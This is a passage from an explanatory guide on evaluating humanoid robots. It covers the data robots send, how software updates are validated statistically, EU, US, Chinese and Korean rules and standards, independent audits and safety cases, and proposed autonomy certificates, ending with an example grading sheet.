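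At the end of September 2025, Unitree publicly acknowledged that users had found security vulnerabilities and network-related issues. It said it had fixed most of them and would release the updates soon. The statement is too general to show whether the G1 still sends reports every five minutes, so a buyer should ask for a list of everything the robot sends and who receives it.

Strong security doesn't rule out this kind of problem. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues called the G1's security design "the most mature we have observed in commercial robotics", despite its flaws. Encryption that keeps outsiders from reading the data can also keep the owner from seeing what the robot sends to its maker.

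### What an EU seller must disclose

The EU Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, covers connected products, and a humanoid that sends data over a network is one. Before someone buys or rents such a product, the seller or rental company must state:

- the type, format and estimated volume of data it can generate
- whether it can generate data continuously and in real time
- whether it can store data on the device or on a remote server and, where applicable, for how long
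- how the user can access, retrieve and, where relevant, erase the data

The provider of a related service, such as the robot's app, must also say whether it expects to use the data itself, for what purposes, and whether it will let others use it. A buyer in the EU should therefore have this information before signing.

The Act gives users access to data that a product generates, but it doesn't require a maker to fit an event recorder. It also excludes information derived from the raw data through complex processing, and a maker might argue that this includes the policy's chosen actions. Many small manufacturers are exempt, and a young robot company could be one of them. The access rights belong to the owner or renter, so a babysitter who appears in the footage has to rely on general data protection law.

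Owners can partly check the stated volume, because many home routers show how much each device uploads. A robot that sends only its written entries would upload about half a megabyte a day. An upload of 5 GB is enough for more than an hour of video from both cameras, so an owner who sees that much should ask the maker what the robot sent. The check would miss small reports like Unitree's and anything that a robot such as NEO sends over its own 5G connection.

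## How is an update checked before it changes the robot?

A robot sends data to its maker and receives data back, some of which changes how it moves. An update is any change to the robot's software or learned model after sale, including changes learned from a fleet. A grade profile applies to one software version, so an update can void it even though the robot looks the same.

### Better at ten tasks, worse at the eleventh

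Retraining a robot's learned policy on towels may also change how the robot carries soup, because the policy has no separate rule for each task. In traditional software, a programmer can change the rule for gripping towels without touching the rule for carrying soup.

An update can raise a robot's average success rate while making it much worse at one task. Suppose the update raises the success rate on ten tasks from 90% to 93% but lowers it on an eleventh, carrying soup, from 98% to 78%. The average rises by almost one percentage point, so the maker can truthfully announce an improvement, but the robot is now worse for a family that bought it to take soup to a bedridden parent.

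### NEO's January update

On 12 January 2026, 1X (2026) announced that a new world model would let its home robot NEO act on any spoken or written request, even with tasks and objects it had never encountered. 1X makes the same promise on its website, in *Artificial Intelligence*: "Ask NEO anything and watch it attempt the task entirely autonomously."

A grade given in December for opening the door, fetching things and turning off lights would not cover this. The short list of tasks had limited what could go wrong, and the update removed that limit. 1X's demonstrations include ironing a shirt, although its chief executive has said that NEO can't pick up hot things. They also include brushing a person's hair, which would probably count as physical assistance and need live supervision under LEA, the proposal for site-by-site permissions. So a software update alone can move a robot into a class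 that needs a supervisor.

The technical post from 1X (2026) is more modest than the announcement. 1X tried familiar and new tasks 30 times each and reports that pouring and drawing remain difficult. In a separate test, NEO pulled a tissue from a box in 30% of attempts, or 45% when it could choose the best of eight generated plans. 1X argues that any success rate above zero, across enough tasks, gives NEO something to learn from. That is a reasonable research goal, but a buyer needs a known success rate on a few particular tasks.

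The post also suggests that an update may have made the model worse at familiar tasks. 1X had added 900 hours of video filmed from a person's viewpoint to the training data. People who judged the model's generated videos then accepted more of those showing new tasks, but 1X suspects that the added video diluted the robot's own data and may have lowered the scores on familiar tasks. On the real robot, the one familiar task in the comparison went about equally well with or without the added video. But the comparison wasn't blind, and 30 attempts are too few to rule out a moderate fall, since 27 successes out of 30 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 74% to 97%.

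### From the signed file to the last robot

A sound validation chain has seven steps.

| Step | What it does well | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Signed package | Reveals a forged or altered file | A genuine update that is bad |
| 2. Simulation | Tries thousands of scenes cheaply | Unfamiliar objects, small falls in success |
| 3. Replay of logged incidents | Shows whether old mistakes recur | New mistakes |
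| 4. Fixed physical test set | Measures success on the graded tasks | Anything outside the set |
| 5. Small group of robots | Exposes the update to real buildings | Rare faults |
| 6. Wider release in stages | Finds rare faults before every robot has them | Faults that take months to appear |
| 7. Rollback to the old version | Ends a fault that got through | Harm already done |

The maker should sign the package first, so that every later result refers to the exact file the robots will install. If an engineer changes the file after the physical tests, even to improve it, the signature no longer matches and the tests have to start again.

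Developers test updates in simulation mainly because testing on real robots is slow. In a 2025 technical report, 1X estimates that fully testing one version of a humanoid's policy in varied homes takes days to weeks, and that hundreds to thousands of samples are needed for meaningful statistics. One round of training can produce dozens of candidate versions. 1X therefore built a learned simulator that takes the robot's planned movements, generates a video of the result and predicts whether the attempt will succeed. When the simulator had too little data on air fryers, its video showed the whole appliance sliding off the counter when the robot pulled the tray. It also overestimated success when its training data lacked recordings of failures, and its predictions are still poor for objects missing from that data.

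In a replay, engineers feed the new model the images the robot recorded before an incident. This works only for the first moments, because once the new model chooses a different movement, the old images no longer match what the robot would see. A simulator can supply the later images, and 1X proposes testing every new policy on a collection of its robots' past failures. The collection should also include ordinary successes, because otherwise engineers can't use it to tell whether an update has broken something that used to work.

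The physical test set uses the same objects, positions and lighting for the versions before and after the update, and it should include stops and lost connections. The training team must not train on recordings from it, since the model could then score well on the test without getting better at the task.

Next, the update goes to a small group of owners who have agreed to get it early. If 100 robots each do 50 tasks a day for a week, they complete 35,000 tasks. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 tasks then has a 97% chance of appearing. With only ten robots, the chance is 30%. Without this step, a release to 10,000 robots would cause the fault about 50 times on the first day. The group also has to resemble the other customers, because a fault that occurs only on dark carpets won't appear in homes with pale wooden floors.

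For the last step, the robot needs an onboard copy of the previous version. It should change versions only between jobs, while on its charger.

### Why a small fall takes 585 trials

The fixed physical test is the hardest step to do properly. Suppose the old version succeeds 98% of the time and the maker wants to know whether the new one has dropped to 95%. The usual design allows a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none, and has 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The number of trials for each version is

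n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.98 × 0.02 + 0.95 × 0.05) ÷ (0.98 − 0.95)² ≈ 585.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting a small drop takes many trials.

| Success falls from 98% to | Trials of each version |
|---|---|
| 80% | About 45 |
| 90% | About 135 |
| 95% | About 585 |
| 97% | About 3,800 |

At three minutes a trial, including putting everything back, 585 trials of each version take 58 hours in total. Testing eleven tasks this way would take more than 640 hours, and the maker would still miss one in five declines of this size. Even if an update changed nothing, there would be roughly a one in four chance that at least one of the eleven tasks appeared significantly worse. Before rejecting an update, a maker should therefore repeat the test with new trials on any task that seems to have declined.

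Robotics research rarely runs this many trials. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) states that 10 to 60 trials per setting is typical, because someone has to reset the scene each time. In 50 trials, a robot whose true success rate has dropped to 95% still has a 28% chance of scoring 98% or better.

### Cheaper ways to compare two versions

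A maker can save trials by testing whether the new version's success rate is at most three percentage points below the old one's, and should have to show this for the update to pass. If both versions really succeed 98% of the time, about 340 trials of each give an 80% chance of showing it. A finding of "no significant difference" should not count as a pass, because a small test can easily produce one even when the new version is worse.

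Pairing the trials can also reduce the number needed. The tester puts the mug in one exact spot, runs the old version, puts the mug back and runs the new one. Only pairs in which one version succeeds and the other fails help show which is better. If the new version fails everywhere the old one did and in some other places too, about 260 pairs are enough to detect the fall in success rate from 98% to 95%. If only half of the old failures recur, the test needs about 430 pairs. If the two versions' failures are unrelated, pairing doesn't reduce the number of trials.

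A sequential test lets the tester look at the results after every trial and stop early. With an ordinary test, someone who keeps adding trials until the result looks significant will eventually find a difference between two identical robots. STEP, a method by Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, sets its stopping limits so that the total risk of a false result stays at the chosen level. It needed up to 32% fewer trials than the best earlier sequential methods.

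Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extend the idea to partial credit, so that a robot that drops the mug just before the shelf scores better than one that never moves. Their method, N-SCORE, resembles a series of bets. To look for a decline, the tester starts with an evidence score of 1 and bets that the old version will do better. After each pair of trials, the tester multiplies the score by

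1 + stake × (old version's result − new version's result),

with the stake chosen before the trial. If the stake is 0.5, the old version completes the task (1) and the new one gets 40% of the way (0.4), the score rises by a factor of 1.3. Twelve such results in a row would take it past 20, and the tester could stop. If the old version is no better, the score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however often the tester looks.

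N-SCORE needed up to 70% fewer trials than tests of a fixed size. A maker may not save that many with a robot that rarely fails, because when both versions complete the task, the score is multiplied by 1 and the pair adds no evidence. At a 98% success rate, most pairs end that way. Partial credit can also reward the wrong behavior. A robot that carries soup nine-tenths of the way and then spills it on someone could score higher than one that leaves the soup in the kitchen, even though the spill is worse.

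Simulated trials cost less than physical ones but can't replace them yet. According to 1X's report, a simulator that correctly predicts 70% of outcomes picks the better of two versions 90% of the time when their real success rates differ by 15 percentage points. To detect a three-point fall, the same simulator would need about 23,500 attempts with each version if it were equally likely to misjudge a success and a failure. If it were more likely to misjudge one than the other, even a million attempts could give the wrong answer.

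### LEA's limits on robots that learn

Some robots change without a numbered release from their maker. LEA has four learning modes, and each limits how much autonomy a site may allow.

| Learning mode | How behaviour changes | Highest autonomy level |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | It doesn't | A4, limited high autonomy |
| Gated updates | Only through numbered releases, tested for regressions | A4 |
| On-site learning | The robot learns where it works | A3, conditional autonomy |
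| Fleet learning | The robot learns from other robots | A2, supervised, unless each site has its own gate |

Eide and Holt justify the caps by the risk that a robot's behaviour drifts between checks. A robot that learns on site may behave quite differently after a month. This is a good argument for separating the first two modes from the others, because a gated robot, like a frozen one, does not change between releases.

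The difference between A3 and A2 is harder to defend. With fleet learning, a bad lesson can reach every robot at once, but the maker can test the model centrally before the robots use it. On-site learning produces a version that exists in only one building and that nobody else has tested. Eide and Holt offer no data on which risk is larger. The caps also treat all learning alike, although a robot that learns where the plates go has changed much less than one that learns a new way to lift people.

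Gated updates justify the A4 cap only if the gate is strict, and Eide and Holt don't specify how many trials a regression test needs. They also don't explain whether an update resets the 400 supervised hours required for A3 in their care home example. A robot that works eight hours every day logs 240 hours in a month, so it would never reach 400 if each monthly update reset the count. If updates never reset it, the robot's record could combine hours from several different models. A workable compromise would carry over the hours for each task once the new version has passed the fixed test for that task.

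### What cars and medical devices do

UN Regulation 156 has been in force since January 2021 and covers software updates to cars, lorries, trailers and farm vehicles (UN, 2021). For each update, the manufacturer records its purpose, the functions it may affect, whether any of those functions needed official approval and whether the update passed verification, according to Lexploria's copy of the text. The manufacturer must also consider whether earlier test results still cover the vehicle. The same check would suit robots well. Any earlier test results for NEO would not have covered it after its January update.

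The rules also cover installation. Slides by Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis, list requirements to inform the user before an update, to have enough power for it and to restore the previous version if it fails. "Fails" here refers to the installation, so an update that installs correctly but makes the robot clumsier would not trigger the restoration. According to GlobalAutoRegs's description of the guidance, the approval authority relies on documents, presentations and audits, so it scrutinises the process more than the behaviour of each new version.

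The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a stricter rule for medical devices. A manufacturer generally needs a new review when a software change could significantly alter safety or effectiveness, according to McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Devices*. The manufacturer can instead get a set of changes approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the changes, their effects, and how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them.

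For a hospital's linen robot, a plan might allow the maker to retrain the grip on new kinds of bags, as long as success on the fixed test drops no more than two points and the speed limit stays the same. The maker could then improve the robot every month without having it regraded each time. A plan like this can't cover "any request the user can think of", because nobody can describe in advance how to test that.

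The FDA's approach is better for changes the maker can foresee, and the question about old test results in Regulation 156 is better for unforeseen changes. A buyer can write both into a contract, though neither set of rules was designed for humanoids.

### Two European laws

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for products with digital elements, which would normally include a humanoid robot that connects to a network. It entered into force on 10 December 2024. As adopted, its duty to report actively exploited vulnerabilities applies from 11 September 2026, and most of its other duties apply from 11 December 2027.

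Article 13 of the Cyber Resilience Act (European Union, 2024) requires manufacturers to support a product for at least five years, or for its expected period of use if that is shorter. *Provide security updates throughout the support period*, a guide to the Act, explains that security fixes must be free and separate from new features. For a robot owner, this separation matters as much as the five years, because someone who prefers the way the robot already carries soup should still be able to get security fixes without changing it. However, the Act deals with security and doesn't require a manufacturer to show that a new model handles plates as well as the old one.

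The Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, covers harm caused by a bad update. EU countries have to put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date. It treats software as a product, and an injured person doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was negligent. The manufacturer can't avoid liability by showing that the robot was safe when it was sold if the defect came from a later update under its control, or if it failed to supply an update that the robot needed to stay safe.

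The injured person still has to show that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the harm, although courts can presume either in some circumstances. Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, so a warehouse can't use it to recover losses from a missed day of work. According to the directive's recitals, a manufacturer should not be liable for the lack of a safety update if it supplied the update and the owner didn't install it.

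### What to put in the contract

A hospital can negotiate these terms, while a household can mostly only ask about them before it pays.

| Subject | Reasonable term |
|---|---|
| Notice | Two weeks, with the changes and the test results for each graded task |
| Delay | Up to 90 days for new features and models, without losing other functions |
| Urgent security fixes | At once, with no change to the learned model |
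| Support period | A fixed end date, at least five years away |
| Return to the old version | On request for 60 days, with the security fixes kept |

The buyer's right to delay an update should expire, because the maker can't be expected to support many versions at once and because an unlimited right would leave some robots running models with known dangerous faults. If the maker discovers that a model drops people during lifts, it should disable lifting on every robot that day, even if the contract requires advance notice.

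The contract should also specify which changes require a new grade. The EU Machinery Regulation has a test for substantial modifications, but a buyer needs to distinguish between changes more finely than that.

| Change | What somebody has to test again |
|---|---|
| Security fix, learned model unchanged | Start-up, stops and loss of connection |
| Retrained model, same tasks | Every graded task, and stops |
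| New task | The new task in full, and the old ones if the model changed |
| Higher speed, force or load | Stopping distance, falls and contact with people |
| On-site or fleet learning switched on | Everything, under supervision until it passes |

A family can't run 585 trials, but it can catch a large decline by having the robot carry a bowl of cold water ten times after each update, along the route it normally takes with the soup. A robot that succeeds 98% of the time has less than a 2% chance of spilling twice or more. If the update has lowered its success rate to 78%, that chance is 68%, so two spills are a good reason to ask for the old version back.

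## Who can check the maker's answers?

A family can test its robot after an update by having it carry ten bowls of water. But the family can't inspect the maker's accident reports or safety plans, or examine how the stop function works. For those, it has to believe the maker or find somebody independent who has looked.

### Declaration, acceptance test and audit

A declaration is the maker's own statement that the robot meets certain requirements or performs in a certain way. It establishes what the maker has promised, and the maker may be the only practical source for some facts, such as the number of injuries at other customers' sites. It doesn't establish that the promise is true, and some declarations are too vague to check. Mondaq's *Humanoid Robots In The Home*, an article by a US product liability lawyer, puts 1X's NEO at "roughly 60-70% autonomy", with a remote operator supplying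 the rest. That could be a share of tasks, hours or movements, and if a maker declared such a figure, nobody could check it without knowing which.

In an acceptance test, the buyer tries the robot on site before paying in full, using the buyer's own floors, objects and staff. The test shows how one robot, running one software version, performed in that building. If the hospital's linen robot moves 300 bags without dropping any, the hospital can be 95% confident that it drops fewer than 1 in 100 under those conditions. The test would probably miss a fault that occurs once in 10,000 bags, and it would be unsafe to have a child run at the robot to test its response.

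In an independent audit, someone with no stake in the sale examines the maker's documents, watches tests and reads records from robots already at work. The audit establishes whether the evidence supported the maker's claims at the time, but it can't prove that the robot is safe. If the maker chooses everything the auditor sees, the audit adds little to the maker's own declaration.

### The safety plan at Figure

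A lawsuit against Figure shows how much a buyer may not see. Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, filed the complaint in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He claims that Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives, and that it had dismissed several of his proposals for reducing risk because it wanted a robot on the market quickly.

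Thubron's *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?* lists the more specific allegations. Gruendel says he warned the chief executive and chief engineer that the robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull. He also says that a malfunctioning robot cut a quarter-inch-deep gash into a steel refrigerator door. He had prepared a safety plan for two prospective investors, and he alleges that the company "gutted" it the same month it closed a large investment round.

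Figure says that it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance, and that his allegations are false and it will discredit them in court. The press has not reported a ruling or settlement since, so the allegations remain unproven. Anyone who wants to rely on them should check the court's docket first.

A customer watching a Figure robot fold towels could not have found out whether the allegations are true. The evidence would be force measurements, a report on the refrigerator and successive versions of the safety plan, all of which belong to the company. An auditor could ask for these, and ask who removed a safety measure and why. If the allegations are false, the same documents would help to clear Figure.

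### A safety case in three lines

An auditor usually starts with the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated place. Here is a very short one for an imaginary home robot:

- Claim: in the hallway, the robot comes to a halt before a child running towards it at 2 m per second can reach it.
- Argument: the robot detects a child at a distance of 3 m and halts within one second. In that second the child covers 2 m and the robot, at its top speed of 0.5 m per second, covers at most 0.5 m, which leaves half a metre.
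- Evidence: in 300 trials with a child-sized dummy on a dry floor, software version 4.2 always detected the dummy at 3 m and halted in time.

This format makes the weak points easy to find. Many children run faster than 2 m per second. At 3 m per second, the child and the robot would together cover 3.5 m, so the argument fails. The evidence also has gaps. The dummy was upright and in the open, but a real child may crawl or come out from behind a door, and 300 successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 1%. A two-legged robot can stop in time and then fall onto the child, so the full case also needs a claim about balance.

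The weakness of a safety case is that its author normally wants it to succeed. In 2006, a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. In his official review, Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers, partly because the people who wrote it assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway. He also blamed the independent adviser for failing to do its job properly. A good auditor therefore looks for evidence against each claim, rather than only checking that it has a document attached.

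### An audit from documents to updates

For the linen robot, the auditor first reads the operating conditions, the safety case, the list of known failures and the results of earlier tests, and checks that the software file used in those tests matches the one on the hospital's robot. At this stage the auditor should also interview safety engineers privately, because a finished safety plan doesn't show which proposals the managers turned down.

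The next check is a set of witnessed tests, which the auditor chooses and watches while the maker's staff run them. Some should include deliberate faults, since waiting for a sensor to fail by itself could take years. The maker has to state beforehand how the robot should respond, or the maker could describe whatever happens as the intended fallback.

| Fault introduced | Correct response | What a failure would reveal |
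|---|---|---|
| A cloth over the main camera | Puts the bag down and asks for help | The robot goes on working from an old image |
| The force sensor reads zero with a bag in the hand | Refuses to carry the bag | The weight limit depends on one unchecked sensor |
| Commands from the remote operator arrive 800 ms late | Slows down | The robot detects only a dead connection |
| The computer running the learned policy freezes | A separate controller stops the robot within a second | The stop depends on the part that failed |

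These tests can show only how the robot handles faults that somebody thought of, and combinations of faults are easy to forget.

The auditor then reads a sample of logs from robots in use. An Agility safety engineer argues in ZDNet Korea's *애질리티로보틱스 "휴머노이드, 집보다 공장이 먼저* that a robot earns trust through its operating history, which is right as long as somebody else can read the history. The auditor, not the maker, should draw the sample. Suppose 200 robots each worked for 30 days, which makes 6,000 robot-days, and the auditor reads the logs of 60 days picked at random. If 5% of all days contain an intervention that the maker left out of its statistics, the chance of finding at least one is

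1 − 0.95<sup>60</sup> ≈ 95%.

If only 1% of days contain one, the chance falls to 45%. So the auditor should also read every log from a day with an injury or a fall, since a random sample would probably miss most of those days.

The auditor may not be able to tell from a log alone that it is incomplete, but can compare it with records the robot doesn't write, such as the remote operators' work schedules, the repair bills and the ward's accident book. If an operator's station recorded a session at 14:03 and the log shows the robot working alone at that time, the auditor needs an explanation before trusting the rest of the log.

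Surveillance continues for as long as the certificate is valid. The maker reports every update and every serious incident, and the auditor repeats the tests that the change could affect. Some visits should be unannounced. Without surveillance, the robot may be running a different software version from the certified one within a month.

### When European law requires an outsider

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), becomes mandatory on 20 January 2027, according to a guide by the safety company Pilz (2023). For most machines, the maker may do the whole assessment itself, sign a declaration and attach the CE marking. The annexes listed by EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work, also contain procedures that involve a notified body, an organisation that an EU country has authorised to do checks such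 as examining a sample of the product or verifying a single unit. The maker chooses and pays the notified body.

According to a European Parliament summary, an outside assessment is compulsory for only six categories. Four cover conventional equipment such as vehicle lifts. The other two cover safety components and systems built into machinery, but only if they use machine learning, have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" and ensure a safety function.

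A learned policy that folds towels doesn't ensure a safety function. If a laser scanner and a hand-written program stop the robot, the maker may be able to assess the whole robot in-house, without an outsider checking how it folds. A walking humanoid is harder to classify because it needs its balance software to make a protective stop without falling. If that software is learned, the maker will struggle to argue that it plays no part in a safety function.

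Cristal Standards (2025), a consultancy, points out that the regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". The term may cover only systems that keep learning after sale, or it may also cover the far more common ones that finish learning beforehand. Under the narrow reading, a maker could avoid the outside assessment by freezing the model before sale. The wide reading would serve buyers better, because freezing a network stops its behaviour from drifting but doesn't make it easier to inspect.

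The regulation's Annex III also requires a self-evolving system to be able to record data about its safety-related decisions, and those data must remain available for a year. A log of the safety software versions installed after sale must remain available for five years. However, both exist to demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request. The rule gives a family no right to the records, even if their robot has fallen on someone.

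The definition of a substantial modification has a similar limit, because it excludes any update that the maker planned, however much the update changes what the robot attempts. It covers a physical or digital change that the maker didn't foresee or plan, that creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and that requires new protective devices or extra measures for stability or strength. Whoever makes such a change takes on the maker's duties, so a warehouse that retrains its robot to lift heavier boxes, and then needs new barriers, could legally become a manufacturer.

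### The machinery rules and the amended AI Act

The EU's AI Act originally put high-risk rules on top of the machinery rules. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*, moved machinery to a different section of the Act's Annex I. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that, in principle, a maker no longer needs a separate assessment under the AI Act. Instead, the European Commission has to write the Act's high-risk requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these should apply by 2 August 2028.

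DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), a statement by an industry association, welcomes the end of double assessment, which it says will save a typical small or medium-sized company up to €600,000 in the first year. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe’s workers* objects that AI increasingly does the work of mechanical safeguards, so a failure can injure or kill. Two assessments of the same stop function would add cost without necessarily finding more faults. But a single assessment protects workers only if it contains the requirements of both, which depends on what the Commission writes.

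Until then, robots can go on sale under the current machinery rules. Makers also lack harmonised standards, which are European standards that give a product a legal presumption of conformity if the maker follows them. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), makers have to assess risks against current technical standards and take account of the state of science, so an auditor can ask a maker which standards it used and why it left others out. A hospital should also ask whether its robot counts as a medical device. DIGITALEUROPE complains that medical devices still fall under both sets of rules, which burdens the maker but gives the hospital more evidence to ask for.

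### UL 3300 for service robots

The United States has no coherent set of rules for home humanoids, according to an article on Mondaq. The nearest thing to a general safety test is UL 3300, a voluntary standard for service robots, such as those that guide shoppers or keep people company at home. According to The Robot Report, its main requirements are a speed limit and object detection that suit the robot's size, and sound and light signals that show where the robot is and where it is heading. The standard also covers fire, electric shock and contact with vulnerable people.

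A maker normally pays a laboratory for this kind of test. A pass is useful evidence about those hazards, but it doesn't show whether the robot can load a dishwasher without help. Certification companies such as UL Solutions usually return to the factory for inspections. That works well for a hair dryer, which will still be the same product in a year, but software updates may change a robot. The buyer should ask which software version the laboratory tested and whether the certificate still applies after an update.

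### What ISO 13482 leaves to the maker

ISO 13482, the standard for personal care robots, dates from 2014. ISO (2014) noted that nobody then had complete, internationally recognised data on how hard a robot can hit someone before it causes pain or injury. BSI, the British standards body, says the standard is being revised because it didn't adequately cover the hazards of particular types of robot, and because some of its requirements didn't fit the parts that makers could buy. The revision could therefore loosen some requirements as well as add others.

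IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), an interview with the South Korean technology policy researcher Jae-Seong Lee, criticises the revision. According to the magazine's introduction, the revision sets no limits, proposes no test methods and has no means of enforcement. Lee makes the narrower claim that these are missing for hazards that arise when a person and a robot react to each other. For instance, a robot that hesitates in a doorway may tempt an elderly man to squeeze past just as it starts moving again. The hazard doesn't come from a fault in either one, so an engineer could not find it by examining the robot alone.

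The broad version of the complaint is overstated. The contents list published by ISO shows that the 2014 edition already has clauses on required safety performance, stopping and limits to the robot's working space. A companion report, ISO/TR 23482-1, describes test methods. But according to BSI's *Robotics application of ISO 13482 safety related test methods*, the maker decides which tests its robot needs, based on its own risk assessment, and may use other tests. Lee's narrower claim therefore still holds, because a maker that never thought of the man in the doorway won't test for him.

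Carole Franklin of A3, a US trade association for automation, points out in ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* that standards aren't law, but companies have to follow them once customers or regulators demand certification. A large hospital group could demand certification today. The ISO committee is not known to have replied publicly to Lee.

Lee also argues that tighter operating conditions can't make a home robot safe. Children, visitors, pets and clutter are the normal state of a home, he says, and a robot that is safe only with healthy adults in tidy rooms isn't really a domestic robot. This is a fair warning against letting a maker earn a grade by excluding the people its robot would find hardest to work around safely. Stated conditions are still useful, though, because they can show a family that the robot isn't fit to work around their grandmother. Lee also wants older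 people to have a say in the standard, since somebody has to decide whose way of walking counts as normal. An auditor can start by recruiting testers who use walking frames.

### China and South Korea

China released a standards system for humanoid robots on 28 February 2026. According to SESEC's *China’s First Standards System for Humanoid Robots and Embodied Intelligence*, more than 120 research institutes, companies and users helped a government committee develop it. The system covers six areas, from common terms and components to safety and ethics, and came with an initial list of 52 standards.

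The Chinese system is mostly a plan for standards. SESEC gives the status of 14 selected projects, none of which was a finished standard at the time. Five were at the drafting stage, three were open for comment, and the others ranged from preliminary research to awaiting approval. One, on grading the intelligence of robots and other embodied systems, was cancelled. A maker that claims to follow the system should therefore name the standard and its status.

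In June 2026, the same committee launched a platform in Beijing to track each humanoid from development to recycling. Beijing Municipal Government's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026) describes a future identity number of 29 characters: two for the country, four for the company, six for the model and 17 for the individual robot. The announcement mentions no performance test, so the number will not show whether a robot works well. It could still help an auditor, who needs a complete list of robots to draw a fair sample of logs. The number doesn't include the software version, so the auditor has to record that separately.

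South Korea is at an earlier stage, though its government has more leverage as a customer. Its robot industry institute has begun drafting safety and performance guidelines for humanoids, and tests on real robots will follow, according to 김 (2026), in *휴머노이드 가이드라인 마련 착수…내년 시범보급 등 확산 대응*. The government plans to buy and distribute about 1,700 robots in 2027, and could buy only those that pass the tests. 전 (2026) reports in *가전은 놓고 쓰지만 로봇은 돌아다닌다...LG전자, ‘안전 검증’ 나선다* that LG Electronics, which aims to unveil a two-legged robot in the first quarter of 2027, is working with the same institute on safety verification. Early access to a real robot should improve the tests, but the institute will have to treat LG's competitors the same way.

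### Certificates for autonomy

Laws and safety standards mostly deal with injury. Feng and colleagues propose a certificate for autonomy. They designed it for software agents, such as a program that researches a topic online, and its five levels depend on the user's role.

| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work, and calls on the agent for help |
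| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the work and can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences while the agent leads |
| 4 | Approver | Steps in only when the agent is stuck or needs consent |
| 5 | Observer | Watches, with an off-switch as the only control |

The certificate states the highest level of autonomy at which the agent may work, given its technical specifications and surroundings. To get one, the developer submits the agent with an "autonomy case", which is like a safety case except that the developer argues that the agent never acts above the stated level. The assessor then runs private tests. Staying within that level is the right thing to prove for a robot that should ask before shredding papers, because a robot that can shred them on its own may do so without asking.

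The evaluation that Feng and colleagues sketch is less convincing. An agent first attempts a set of tasks without help. If it misses the required success rate, the user helps a little more in each round until it reaches that rate, and the amount of help determines the level. This measures how much help an agent needs, so a clumsy robot would get a low level, which sounds cautious, even if in daily use it never asked for help and broke things. Level 5 doesn't suit a walking humanoid either, because the off-switch would make it fall.

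CRAB, the certification layer of Eide and Holt's proposal, was designed for robots. It scores eight abilities of the complete robot. Six are practical: situational awareness, planning, interaction with people, self-correction, coping with unfamiliar tasks, and energy use. The other two are keeping within its authority and explaining its decisions, and in the healthcare version these count double and have minimum scores. In that version, the assessor also observes the robot for 8 to 12 hours on night shifts, long enough to see it deal with a low battery or a confused resident.

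CRAB suits a care home better than a safety test alone, because it would examine whether the robot refuses the resident who asks for insulin. But Eide and Holt acknowledge that they haven't fully specified how to build the scenarios, score them or ensure that assessors reach similar results. Until they do, one assessor might give a robot 920 and another might give it 780. They also propose anchoring signed results in a blockchain, which they concede would show that nobody had altered a result but not that the assessor was competent.

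| Question | Autonomy certificate | CRAB |
|---|---|---|
| Who issues it? | A public agency, non-profit organisation or company | Undecided |
| Who pays the assessor? | Not specified | Not specified |
| What does the assessor test? | Whether the agent stays at or below its level | Eight abilities, in one field of work |
| When does it lapse? | When the specifications or surroundings change | At some point, but with no fixed term |

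### Who pays the assessor

Both proposals leave out who pays the assessor, which may matter more than the scoring. An assessor who depends on the maker for the next contract has a reason to be lenient, and a maker that can choose its assessor has an incentive to pick a lenient one.

In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors. In the experiment, some factories instead got a randomly assigned auditor, who earned a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that some of the readings would be rechecked. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from changing how auditors were paid.

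Hospitals or insurers could set up a similar fund for robots and assign the assessors themselves. The cost per robot would depend on how many robots of the same model the tests cover. Assuming an audit costs €100,000, it would add €100 to the price of each robot if it covers 1,000 of them, or €5,000 if it covers 20. Each hospital would still have to pay for its own acceptance test, because checks of a particular building can't be shared.

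## What does a completed grade look like for one robot and one job?

The example sheet below shows how a buyer could record a maker's answers to all seven questions. It is based on the evidence for each question, but no standards body has adopted it and no maker has to fill it in. It grades an imaginary two-legged humanoid, 163 cm tall and weighing 66 kg, on moving bins in a fenced warehouse aisle and on tidying the kitchen of a home where a four-year-old lives. The robot runs the same software in both places.

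The grades describe the evidence behind each answer:

- 0: the maker has no answer, or the robot fails a test
- 1: the maker gives a specific answer in writing
- 2: the buyer's own test at the site agrees with that answer
- 3: somebody independent has tested it for this job and this software version

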